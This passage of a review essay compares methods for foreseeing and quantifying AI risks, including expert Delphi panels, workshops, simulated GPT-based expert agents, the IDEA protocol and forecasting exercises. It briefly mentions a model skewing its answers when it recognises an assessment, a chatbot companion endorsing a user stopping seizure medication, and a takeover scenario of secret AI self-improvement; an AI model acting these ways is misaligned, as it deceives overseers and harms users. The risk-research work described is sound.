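Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of severity. They did this twice, under two assumptions about safeguards, which the researchers call scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers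 described the second scenario in only one sentence because they feared that more detail would anchor the experts' answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

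The panel also rated which groups each risk would hurt and which should deal with it. It rated users and the general public as most vulnerable, and governments and the developers of general-purpose models as most responsible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' summary for the public, bases its case for enforceable rules largely on this gap between who is vulnerable and who is responsible. A workshop of five people could have suggested the same gap, but couldn't have shown that it held across nearly all of the 24 risks.

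### What the panel could not discover

The panel could not add to its list of 24 risks, all of which had appeared in published frameworks, so it could not raise a harm that only a nurse or a bank clerk knows about.

The headings are also broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state building autonomous weapons and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. The widow with the griefbot fits under at least three headings (false information, fraud, and over-reliance), and a score for any of them doesn't assess her case. The researchers acknowledge that two experts rating the same risk may have pictured different routes to catastrophe. They wanted headings that covered everything without overlapping, but according to a footnote in the same paper, the repository's compilers had filed each risk under its most relevant heading without treating the headings as mutually exclusive.

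One of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems that might turn out to be sentient, could not be rated properly because none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered harm to an AI. Experts wrote that they didn't know how to answer, and the researchers left the item out of the main charts. The problem remained even though they had tested the questionnaire on six people beforehand. An open first round might have revealed it earlier, because experts who describe a harm in their own words also show what sort of scale it needs.

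The severity scale may also hide small harms. Its top level starts at a million deaths, so one man having a seizure at the wheel barely registers. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, over-reliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24, but it ranked twentieth by average severity. The researchers suggest that some worries may be easier to call to mind, or that the scale misses part of what concerns people. Over-reliance is probably the closest heading for a company that sells a chatbot companion.

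The comments may contain some new ideas for risk scenarios. One expert described governments and organisations choosing systems they know are biased against a minority, which is the beginning of a scenario. The procedure had no step for turning such a comment into a new item, and experts in later rounds could only use it to adjust a score. In at least one part of the questionnaire, experts also saw an AI-written summary above the full comments, and anyone who read only the summary could easily have missed a remark made by only one person.

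The experts had little room to propose new risks anyway. On average, an expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the risks. For each one, they were asked to give 28 ratings (vulnerability and responsibility for seven kinds of actor, and vulnerability for 14 industries) and to distribute 100 points twice. Answering everything for eight risks would take 224 ratings and 16 distributions of points. An organiser who wants new risks from a Delphi panel should probably ask for them in a separate first round and ask for less scoring afterwards.

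### The share that goes to "other"

An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to estimate how likely each of five described scenarios was to have been the cause. The five included a takeover by a superintelligent system, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse. A sixth option covered any other scenario, so respondents could also estimate how likely it was that the list had missed the cause.

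The researchers disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and they gave "other" a substantial share. A survey with a fixed list should always include an "other" option, because it is an easy way to check whether respondents think the list is complete. To learn what is missing, the survey also has to ask respondents what they had in mind, which means asking them to generate scenarios.

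### People who write scenarios alone

Some researchers ask for whole scenarios in a questionnaire. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had 119 people write scenarios about what generative AI could do to the news. The participants were news consumers, technology developers and content creators, and each wrote alone, online. The researchers then coded the scenarios into themes and compared the three groups.

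*Particip-AI* (Mun et al., 2024) surveyed 295 members of the public, who thought up uses for AI and the harms and benefits that might follow. It found that the harms they named, which included a loss of trust in AI and in institutions, complemented those experts had defined. This means only that the public's list included different harms, and a company would still have to judge which of them could happen.

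People who write alone don't have to wait their turn to speak, and they avoid fixating on each other's ideas as a group can. A hundred people writing alone also produce a hundred stories, far more than a threatcasting session of the same size. But nobody questions a story while its author is writing it. Someone filling in a web form can leave out the US government and never notice, while at the vignettes workshop another participant could point out that the government would surely have stepped in by then. An organiser could recover some of this scrutiny by sending each story to another participant for one written question and then returning it to the author, which amounts to a two-round Delphi panel for stories.

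### Experts, laypeople and simulated agents

Fröhling and colleagues compared people with simulated experts. They used the Futures Wheel on four AI products chosen to range from familiar to hypothetical: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a griefbot, and a "death app", an imagined service that matches providers with people who want to end their lives.

The simulated experts were six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each prompted to feel a particular way about AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the third-ring consequences were risks. The agents formed a simulated nominal group, so they never saw one another's answers, whereas the linked agents that Zhou and colleagues built could respond to each other's ideas. After three rings, each agent sorted its own consequences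 into risks and benefits, and a language model merged the duplicates. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, and 27 to 47 distinct risks remained after sorting and merging.

The human participants were 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople. Among the experts, teachers and other school specialists worked on the toy, psychologists on the griefbot, and doctors and nurses on the death app. Each person filled in a wheel alone on a website. In each group of 42, 24 people had no help and 18 could ask an AI for suggestions. Each group therefore had six people per product and condition, and no one working on the companion could ask for AI help. The participants did not talk to each other, so the study compares real nominal groups with simulated ones and contains no workshop.

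Without AI, six experts listed 7 to 17 distinct risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, and six laypeople listed 14 to 20. With AI help the range was 13 to 33, compared with 26 to 32 on the agents' lists for those products.

These counts depend on the merging rule. The model merged two entries only if they had exactly the same meaning, which left many near-repeats in the agents' lists. At least seven of the 21 systemic risks printed for the companion describe worse or overloaded health care. Merging by type of harm would make the list much shorter. The model merged the people's entries by the same rule, but people seem to repeat themselves less when they have to type every line.

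### Were the agents' risks more systemic?

Fröhling and colleagues recruited 170 professionals online to rate 110 risks listed by agents, and another 120 to rate 89 risks listed by people. The raters judged 103 of the agents' risks to be systemic. They also judged all seven of the risks that experts without AI listed for the death app to be systemic. For the other lists from people, the share ranged from 12% (experts without AI, on the griefbot) to 63% (experts with AI, on the death app).

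The gap is smaller in the individual ratings. Raters answered "yes, systemic" 78% to 86% of the time for agents' risks on the toy, griefbot and death app, and 52% to 68% of the time for people's risks. Sorting each risk into systemic or not systemic made this moderate difference much larger.

The instructions probably explain some of what remains. The agents' third-round prompt included a definition of a systemic consequence, adapted from the EU's Code of Practice, and instructions to give effects that could spread at scale and to state each one as a present certainty, much as in a pre-mortem. Fröhling and colleagues print the agents' prompts in full. They describe the people's website as mirroring the agents' procedure, but they don't print its questions, so a reader can't tell whether people had the same definition.

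The answers read as though laypeople and agents had been given different tasks. One layperson wrote that children could lose friends by playing with the toy too much. An agent wrote that social isolation among children is widespread and reduces social cohesion. These are nearly the same harm, and the agent's version counts as systemic largely because of the word "widespread". To test whether people are worse than agents at foreseeing systemic harms, a researcher would have to give both groups the same definition and template, or have an editor rewrite every risk in one style before rating.

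### Likelihood and novelty

Fröhling and colleagues' tables of professional ratings don't support their description of the results. They write in the abstract that experts' risks were "judged more likely", and in the results that people's risks were also more severe and scored low on novelty. The following table shows average ratings on five-point scales, with the agents' score first and then the score for people who worked without AI.

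| Product | Likelihood (agents, people) | Severity (agents, people) | Novelty (agents, people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 3.79, 3.71 | 3.69, 3.44 | 2.88, 3.11 |
| Griefbot | 3.71, 3.12 | 3.68, 3.40 | 2.95, 2.78 |
| Death app | 3.79, 3.81 | 3.78, 3.54 | 2.88, 2.98 |

There are six comparisons between people and agents, including those where people had AI help. People's risks scored higher for likelihood in two, by at most 0.04 points, and the agents' risks scored clearly higher in another two. The agents' risks had higher average severity in all six. No difference in novelty was statistically significant, and people's novelty scores averaged between 2.75 and 3.11, whereas the results section gives a range of 1 to 2.3. The written claims may be based on a smaller set of ratings by seven specialists, which these tables leave out.

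The raters did find people's risks easier to understand. For the toy, they thought they would need to learn much more before working with an agent's risk than with a person's (3.60 against 2.54). They also rated people's risks for the toy and the death app as more plausible and more specific to the product. For the griefbot, they rated the agents' risks as more plausible and much more useful for policy (4.03 against 3.16). Which list is better may therefore depend on whether the reader is developing a product or drafting a law.

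### Two groups of raters

Even these corrected figures are less reliable than they look, because a different group rated each set, and that can hide a real difference. People judge an item partly by comparison with the others they see. If the agents' risks deserved severity scores from 3 to 5 and the people's risks deserved 1 to 3, raters who saw only one set might still use the whole scale for it, and both sets would then average about 3.

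Differences between the two groups of raters can create a false difference in scores. Developers made up 27% of the first group and 19% of the second, and if developers rate more harshly, the agents' scores would be lower. The statistical tests can't separate such effects from the quality of the risks. The tests also compared more than 3,000 individual ratings, although the human risks came from groups of six people and the agents' risks from a single list per product, so six other psychologists might have written a very different griefbot list.

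The screening probably raised the systemic scores on both sides. Before the rating began, the researchers showed every rater an example they had classed as systemic and kept only the raters who agreed. This is a fair test of attention, but it also removes people who define "systemic" more strictly.

A better design would shuffle the two sets of risks together and give every rater a mixture. This would have required nothing extra, since the rating form was the same and the raters didn't know where the risks came from.

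### What seven specialists added

Seven specialists did see both sets. Fröhling and colleagues call them domain leaders, although four were doctoral candidates, and the first two came from a mailing list at the researchers' own organisation. In interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, each specialist reviewed a list of risks for the toy, the griefbot or the death app, set aside the ones that weren't systemic, and named what was missing.

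The specialists judged about three-quarters of the agents' risks to be systemic, compared with 94% for the online raters. They thought some entries applied to any AI product and others were too vague, such as "changes in family values". Several liked not having to start from a blank page.

The specialists added 19 risks in total. For the toy, one asked what would happen if a child told only the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Another risk they added was the waste from mass-producing the toys. For the griefbot, they added that the software might take over arranging funerals and that someone could use data about a person's grief for blackmail. For the death app, they added that a grey market in drugs could develop and that local governments could use the service to put pressure on vulnerable groups.

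Not all nineteen were risks the agents had missed. The agents' list for the death app already included the coercion of vulnerable people, and the specialist made that entry specific enough for a lawyer to use by saying who would do the coercing. The agents do seem to have missed the risk of a child confiding in a toy, and also the risk from waste, since none of their final lists included an environmental risk.

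Running the model more often may not close that gap. Over 30 runs, the number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20, and the mix of topics was almost identical from run to run. The agents had reached saturation by the usual test, yet a specialist named an environmental harm in a single interview. Fröhling and colleagues suggest telling the agents to consider each category of harm in turn. This would probably help them identify environmental harms, but it would not help with harms that fit none of the categories.

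### The methods side by side

| Method | Output | Cost | Anonymity | Depth | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | New risks, mostly fragments | Hours of each expert's time, then sorting | None in the room | High if the group builds full chains | Waiting to speak, fixation, few people |
| Survey with a fixed list | Scores | One sitting per person | Usually full | Low | No new items; one heading covers many events |
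| Delphi panel | Revised scores, with reasons | Several questionnaires over months | Among the panel | Moderate, in the comments | Dropouts; pull towards the majority; new items only if the first round is open |
| Individual scenario writing | Stories | One sitting per person, then coding | Among the writers | Moderate to high | Nobody questions the gaps |
| Simulated agents | Long lists of short cascades | Cents per run, then checking | Not relevant | Low | Repetition, the same blind spots in every run, no private knowledge |

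Few of the differences in this table come from direct comparisons. Psychologists have compared groups that talk together with people working alone, but mostly with students and everyday topics. Fröhling and colleagues compared individuals with agents on the same products, but the doubts about instructions and raters described earlier apply. Zhou and colleagues matched workshop risks with model-generated ones, but only to see how many of the workshops' risks the models had also found.

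The other differences are inferred from how each method works. No study appears to have given the same AI product to a workshop, a Delphi panel and a group of people writing alone, then merged the three lists under one rule. It is a reasonable guess that workshops go deeper than Delphi panels, because people in a room can question one another immediately. This may not hold for sensitive subjects, where an expert might write something in an anonymous comment that they wouldn't say in front of a colleague.

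## Putting probabilities on workshop scenarios

A workshop's list of scenarios doesn't show which ones a company should spend money on, and the Delphi panel of 272 experts rated only broad headings. To choose, someone has to estimate how often each scenario would happen and how much damage it would do, usually without past cases to count.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi panel in which the experts talk to one another between rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it to estimate how much language models help cybercriminals. Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. The coordinator shows everyone the estimates and leads a discussion of the largest disagreements. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator combines the second estimates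 mathematically. The experts don't have to agree or change their answers.

For every quantity, each expert answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that this format reduces overconfidence. People who start from a best guess probably add too narrow a margin around it.

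In the epilepsy scenario, a man's chatbot companion agreed that he could stop taking his tablets. To estimate the chance of a crash, analysts need to know how often users stop once the companion has agreed. In this invented example, a coordinator asks a neurologist, a pharmacist and an engineer, "Of 100 such users, how many will stop?" At first, their best guesses are 20, 10 and 60. The coordinator reports the median, 20, because the engineer's 60 would pull the average up to 30.

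In the discussion, the engineer explains that he counted anyone who skipped a single dose. The coordinator changes the question to "stop for at least a week". The neurologist says that many of her patients already want to stop, and the pharmacist raises her guess. Their second answers are:

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Interval rescaled to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
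| Neurologist | 12 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 12 to 40 |
| Pharmacist | 5 | 20 | 14 | 60% | 2 to 22 |
| Engineer | 8 | 62 | 26 | 90% | 10 to 58 |
| Average | | | 20 | | 8 to 40 |

The pharmacist's interval is narrow partly because she is only 60% sure of it, so the last column rescales it to 80% confidence. A common method is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the interval by 80 and divide by the stated confidence. Her lowest value is 9 below her best guess of 14, and 9 × 80/60 = 12, so her rescaled interval starts at 2.

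If companions endorse stopping 1,000 times a year and 1% of those who stop then crash, the best estimate is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 2 crashes a year. The interval around the 0.20 gives a range of 0.8 to 4 crashes. When several quantities are uncertain, the methodology fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and has a computer draw values from the curves many times. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so the pharmacist's low figure for one step isn't combined with the engineer's high figure for the next.

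Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on questions whose answers soon became known. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which estimated 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish at one reef. The pooled group estimates almost always beat individual estimates, and estimates improved in the second round, partly because discussion cleared up ambiguous wording. Their paper also cites research in many fields showing that experience and reputation don't predict who will estimate well. Organisers therefore have good reason to average several people's estimates rather than rely on the most eminent person. But monitoring programmes had measured the reef for years, and most AI harms have no comparable records.

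The methodology's developers ran a smaller check on AI risk. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three, and warned him that some might be false. He questioned all three, but his corrections could be mild. For a step they had changed from 50% to 85%, he said the figures were probably a little high and suggested 60%. One forewarned reviewer is weak evidence, but the result suggests that an expert can spot a wrong number without being able to give a precise replacement.

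### When detail makes a story seem likelier

IDEA disciplines how experts answer, but it can't protect them from a persuasive scenario. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction effect, in which people judge a detailed event to be more probable than a simpler event that includes it. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events,

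P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the longer story was easier to believe.

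A risk workshop is meant to supply such reasons, so the preconditions and failed safeguards in a good scenario can also inflate the probability that an estimator gives it. A fully detailed scenario, in which one particular man stops his tablets and hits a wall three weeks later, has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, and its probability isn't useful to know. The estimator's question should cover the whole class of events that the scenario illustrates, for example "a user is injured after a companion endorses stopping prescribed medicine".

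The coordinator can ask experts to estimate the probability of this class before they read the story, then ask again afterwards and have them justify any increase. A story may justify a higher estimate by revealing a route the expert had overlooked, but extra detail alone is not a reason to raise it. If there are enough experts, the coordinator can also give half of them the short version and half the long one. If the long version gets the higher average, the story is distorting the estimates. Asking "how many out of 100?" also helps, since Tversky and Kahneman found that fewer people made the error when they thought in counts.

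Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is another safeguard, because the product falls with every added condition. But it can fall too far when the same factor affects several steps. Suppose an expert gives each of an attack's four steps a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the attacker's AI model is good enough, and each step succeeds 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. To avoid this error, the coordinator has to ask for the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

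A list of steps also leaves out other routes to the same harm. The methodology's developers acknowledge that an expert judging a whole event may allow for routes that a detailed breakdown misses. It is worth estimating the probability both for the class of events as a whole and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, then looking into any large gap.

### Dark Speculation

Carpenter and colleagues built a mathematical model of the consequences of having an incomplete list of scenarios. In a procedure they call dark speculation, one team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of experienced insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. As the teams repeat this, their estimate of total risk becomes more complete.

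They sort catastrophes into observed events, which have already happened, imagined events, which someone has described but which haven't happened, and unimagined events. A workshop moves events from unimagined to imagined. Their basic loss model is

X(t) = sum of Zᵢ for i = 1 to N(t).

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th one. They assume that catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate and that each loss is independent of the others. The expected loss per year is then the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe. The following figures are invented.

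| Kind of event | Events per year | Average loss ($ billion) | Expected yearly loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Imagined | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Unimagined | 0.01 | 80 | 0.8 |
| All | | | 2.3 |

An analyst who uses only historical data estimates $0.5 billion a year. Adding the imagined scenarios raises the estimate to $1.5 billion. The true figure is $2.3 billion, but no analyst can calculate it, because it includes events nobody imagined.

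Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who holds no workshops but still notices some of the imagined risk. If she notices 30% of it, her estimate is $0.5 billion + 0.3 × $1.0 billion = $0.8 billion.

If the imagined events happen at a combined rate of 0.02 a year, there is an 82% chance that none happens in ten years, so the history-only analyst would probably spend a decade believing that her figure was right. She would also underestimate how bad a single year could be. If every event caused exactly the average loss for its kind, including the imagined events would triple the expected loss but raise the standard deviation of yearly losses tenfold, from about $0.7 billion to $7.1 billion. An insurer needs to know this because it has to be able to pay claims in a bad year.

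The comparison almost inevitably favours speculation, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the other analyst's error against the speculator's own estimate. They allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume these average out. A consistent error can reverse the result. If the underwriters put the imagined events at 0.08 a year instead of 0.02, the estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.08 × 50 = $4.5 billion. This is $2.2 billion too high, whereas the estimate from history alone was $1.8 billion too low. The conjunction effect tends to cause this kind of overestimate.

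Counting an event twice has a similar effect. Expected losses can be added together only if the scenarios don't overlap, and two workshop teams may describe one $50 billion event in different words. Counting it twice gives $2.5 billion, already above the true figure. The rule for merging notes therefore affects the risk estimate as well as the length of the list. The steady arrival rate is another simplification, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness.

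### Writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical and give a frightening story a very low probability. This works only if the underwriters are less alarmed than the writers. Otherwise, a single inflated estimate could lead a regulator to halt an acceptably safe product.

They model this arrangement on a survey the US Treasury runs under its terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind blowing north-east, and asks insurers what they would pay out. Insurers estimate the losses but don't have to say how likely the attack is, so the survey is a precedent for only half of what is needed. Estimating losses is the easier half, because an insurer knows which buildings it covers near that corner.

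In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, by contrast, the same participants submitted emerging issues and scored them. Following the IDEA protocol, they scored the issues privately, discussed them and scored them again. People who know the background to each issue are then present for the scoring, whereas separate underwriters may misread a scenario and have nobody to ask. A reasonable compromise is to let the writers answer factual questions during the discussion but leave the estimates to others.

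Underwriters can also estimate the value of a safeguard if the story includes a point where someone could have prevented the harm. Suppose a new safeguard would cut the rate of the imagined events above from 0.02 to 0.005 a year. It would save an average of 0.015 × $50 billion = $0.75 billion a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that per year.

### Forecasts tied to four futures

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combined scenarios with forecasts in a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organisers wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advances, how many organisations lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate. In one, society agrees to stop at roughly the level of the best 2023 models. In another, a company secretly uses AI to improve itself and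 humanity is extinct by 2030.

About 20 AI specialists and professional forecasters took part. The specialists listed developments that would push the world towards each future, and the organisers turned the most important into forecasting questions. Small teams, each with at least one forecaster, answered them. The published forecasts cover these developments rather than the four futures, which was sensible because each future combines so many details that its exact probability would be close to zero.

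Many questions were conditional. Participants put the chance of AI agents improving themselves at 67% if the United States restricted models from calling their own programming interfaces, and 90% if it didn't. They gave the restriction only a 7% chance of passing by 2027. Together these figures imply an overall chance of about 88% (0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%), so the small chance of a restriction barely lowers the risk. Each extra ten percentage points on the restriction's chance of passing would lower the risk by only about 2.3 points.

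Participants also considered adding export controls on powerful models, which they thought would lower the chance of self-improvement to 60%. They put the chance of both policies passing at 5%. In most cases where the restriction passed, the export controls would therefore pass too. By these figures, the restriction alone would lower the risk only to about 85%, though this value is sensitive to rounding. This shows how a conditional forecast for one policy can include the effect of another.

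Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show that a policy causes the difference in risk. Participants thought strict limits on computing power by 2025 were three times as likely if a moderate AI catastrophe came first (30% against 10%). In that case the catastrophe would cause the limits, but a naive reader could conclude that limits make catastrophes more likely.

The forecasts depended just as much on definitions. The median forecast for a moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 was 80%, but the term covered any disaster that led a senior leader from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The median was 2% for a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

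### Meetings, panels and markets

Experts can also estimate probabilities in an ordinary meeting or through a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, traders treat the event as roughly 20% likely.

Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, put 227 people into 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked them ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Their "nominal groups" met and followed the nominal group technique, though the term can also refer to people who work alone and have their answers pooled. The four methods didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi panels matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two.

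All three structured methods improved on the participants' earlier individual estimates, but only the Delphi panels beat a simple average of separate estimates. Nominal groups and markets did about as well as the average. With 11 groups per method, the study could have missed modest differences, but an organiser should at least check whether an expensive procedure does better than averaging. Participants liked the two methods that involved talking, although talking hadn't made them more accurate, and rated markets worst.

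Graefe and Armstrong chose a task in which no participant had relevant information that the others lacked. Discussion may help more in a risk workshop, where each expert knows something the others don't. In the experiments in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, prediction markets seemed most valuable when several group members had valid information, and they did as well as Delphi panels on long-term forecasts.

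Markets are also hard to use for AI scenarios because contracts have to pay out eventually. Traders have little reason to tie up money for ten years over a rare event, and nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. Markets are therefore better suited to forecasting the warning signs of a disaster than the disaster itself.

### Language models as the panel

According to the 2025 methodology, a full risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, because each expert has to estimate tens of quantities at several levels of AI capability. Its developers therefore also tried averaging the answers of five simulated cybersecurity experts. The simulated panel agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts on trends and reasons. The panel's estimates of how much an AI would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the developers swapped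 one hacking benchmark for a similar one. The panel was therefore consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

In 2026 researchers extended the idea to a complete Delphi process called Scalable Delphi, in which language models play varied experts, share their reasons and revise their estimates. They tested it on cybersecurity risk from AI and on how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels. Since nobody can observe the quantities that matter most, they checked whether the method met conditions that any reliable estimator should meet. On quantities with known answers, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values. The estimates improved as the researchers supplied more evidence, and they matched those of human panels on most quantities in three earlier expert studies.

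These results make a simulated panel a serious option for estimation. However, estimates can correlate highly with the truth and still be too high or too low. Estimates that are all exactly twice the truth, for example, have a correlation of 1 with it. The tests also can't show that accuracy on checkable questions carries over to an unprecedented catastrophe, although the same objection applies to human experts.

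With a simulated panel, an analyst can also remove one piece of evidence, run the panel again and see how far the estimate moves. This isn't possible with human experts, because they can't forget a report they have read.

### Doubts about expert estimates

The 22 experts at the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues accepted that risk models need expert judgement, but they had doubts about it. Useful estimates have to come from people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and there are few of them. Even these people struggle to give informed judgements without some data to start from. Skilled general forecasters might be able to answer some questions instead, but participants weren't sure they could answer technical ones, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyber attack.

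Jackson and colleagues also suggest that expert estimates partly make up for weak tests of AI systems. A benchmark may show that a model can write malicious code, but a risk model depends on how often real attackers would succeed with it. When experts estimate this by judgement, the uncertainty remains and is harder to see in the resulting number.

Using AI models to simulate experts is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is under assessment. A capable model might recognise the exercise and skew its answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than a simulated one, even when the simulated panel forecasts equally well.

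Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve its estimates. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that could be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Assuming independence can make the estimate several times too low, as in the four-step attack. Participants doubted that existing data justify very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are.

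They also thought many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because those methods cover only some of the scenarios. Suppose a regulator in the earlier example forbids any product with an expected loss above $2 billion a year. A company that reports its $1.5 billion estimate would pass, although the true figure is $2.3 billion. The same estimate could still help the company choose between two safeguards, because that choice depends on how much each would reduce the risks on the list.

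Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that two models may disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first, and that this agreement may matter more to a decision than either total. The agreement is less reassuring if the same experts supplied the numbers for both models, because both would contain the same mistakes.

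## Checking scenarios against what happened

Experts who agree may share a mistake, so an analyst eventually has to check their scenarios against outside evidence. The analyst can look for hits by checking which scenarios later occurred, and for misses by checking whether what went wrong was on the list. Checking whether two teams agree doesn't require waiting for events, because a second team can list scenarios for the same system right away.

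A list can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. If a griefbot company listed only "hackers steal customer data", that scenario would probably happen within a few years, but the list would miss nearly every other harm to its users. Two teams that prepared from the same article might list almost the same risks and both leave out the worst one.

### When a scenario has not happened

A risk scenario describes what could happen, so it can be sound even if it never does. Suppose that by 2035 nobody has lost their savings on a griefbot's advice. The event may be rare or still to come, or the company may have read the scenario and stopped the griefbot from discussing money, in which case a useful warning would look like a false alarm. To refute the scenario, someone has to show that one of its steps can't happen, for example because banks now block every such transfer. If the scenario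 has a date, a decade without the event may show that the date was wrong without refuting the rest.

A set of scenarios is easier to check than a single one, provided someone has assigned them probabilities. The Delphi panel of 272 experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years, so on average at least 1.8 of them should do so by late 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance that none did would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so five years without a catastrophe would be modest evidence against the panel's estimates. The risks aren't independent, though, which makes that outcome less surprising. The forecast also assumed no new safeguards, so it would no longer apply if governments added some.

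### Gaps that nobody notices

Organisers often end a workshop by asking whether anything is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault Trees* that people are bad at noticing what is missing. Their fault trees set out the reasons a car might fail to start. One had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that left out three of the branches.

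People should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". Suppose, to use invented figures, that mechanics with the full tree put 40 cars under the three branches missing from the short tree and 8 under "all other problems". Mechanics with the short tree should then put 48 under "all other problems". In practice, people spread most of the missing cars over the branches they can see.

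*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of causes they haven't been shown, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment found that failing to think of unseen causes was a broad threat to estimates, and that unclear categories could make it worse. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully.

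The 75 researchers who gave a substantial share to "other" in the 2021 survey of existential scenarios therefore probably still gave it too little. A panel's judgment that a finished list is complete is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Asking new people to write their own lists from scratch is more informative.

*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. So listing "planted investment tips" and "bad advice about money" separately will make griefbot fraud look like a bigger problem than merging them. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. Detail may inflate an estimate mainly when it supplies a reason for the event, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in 1983.

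### Two workshops on one clinic

Health researchers have run two workshops on the same service and checked both lists of hazards against its safety records, a comparison AI researchers mostly haven't made. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients who take the blood-thinning drug warfarin.

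Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The two groups had different members but the same facilitators, and worked on the same day from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. In the first workshop, the facilitators used the Structured What If Technique, going through the diagram and asking questions such as what would happen if nobody obtained the patient list. The second used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis. Its participants worked out how each step could fail, scored each failure for likelihood and severity, and decided which ones needed further analysis.

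| | What-if workshop | Failure-modes workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

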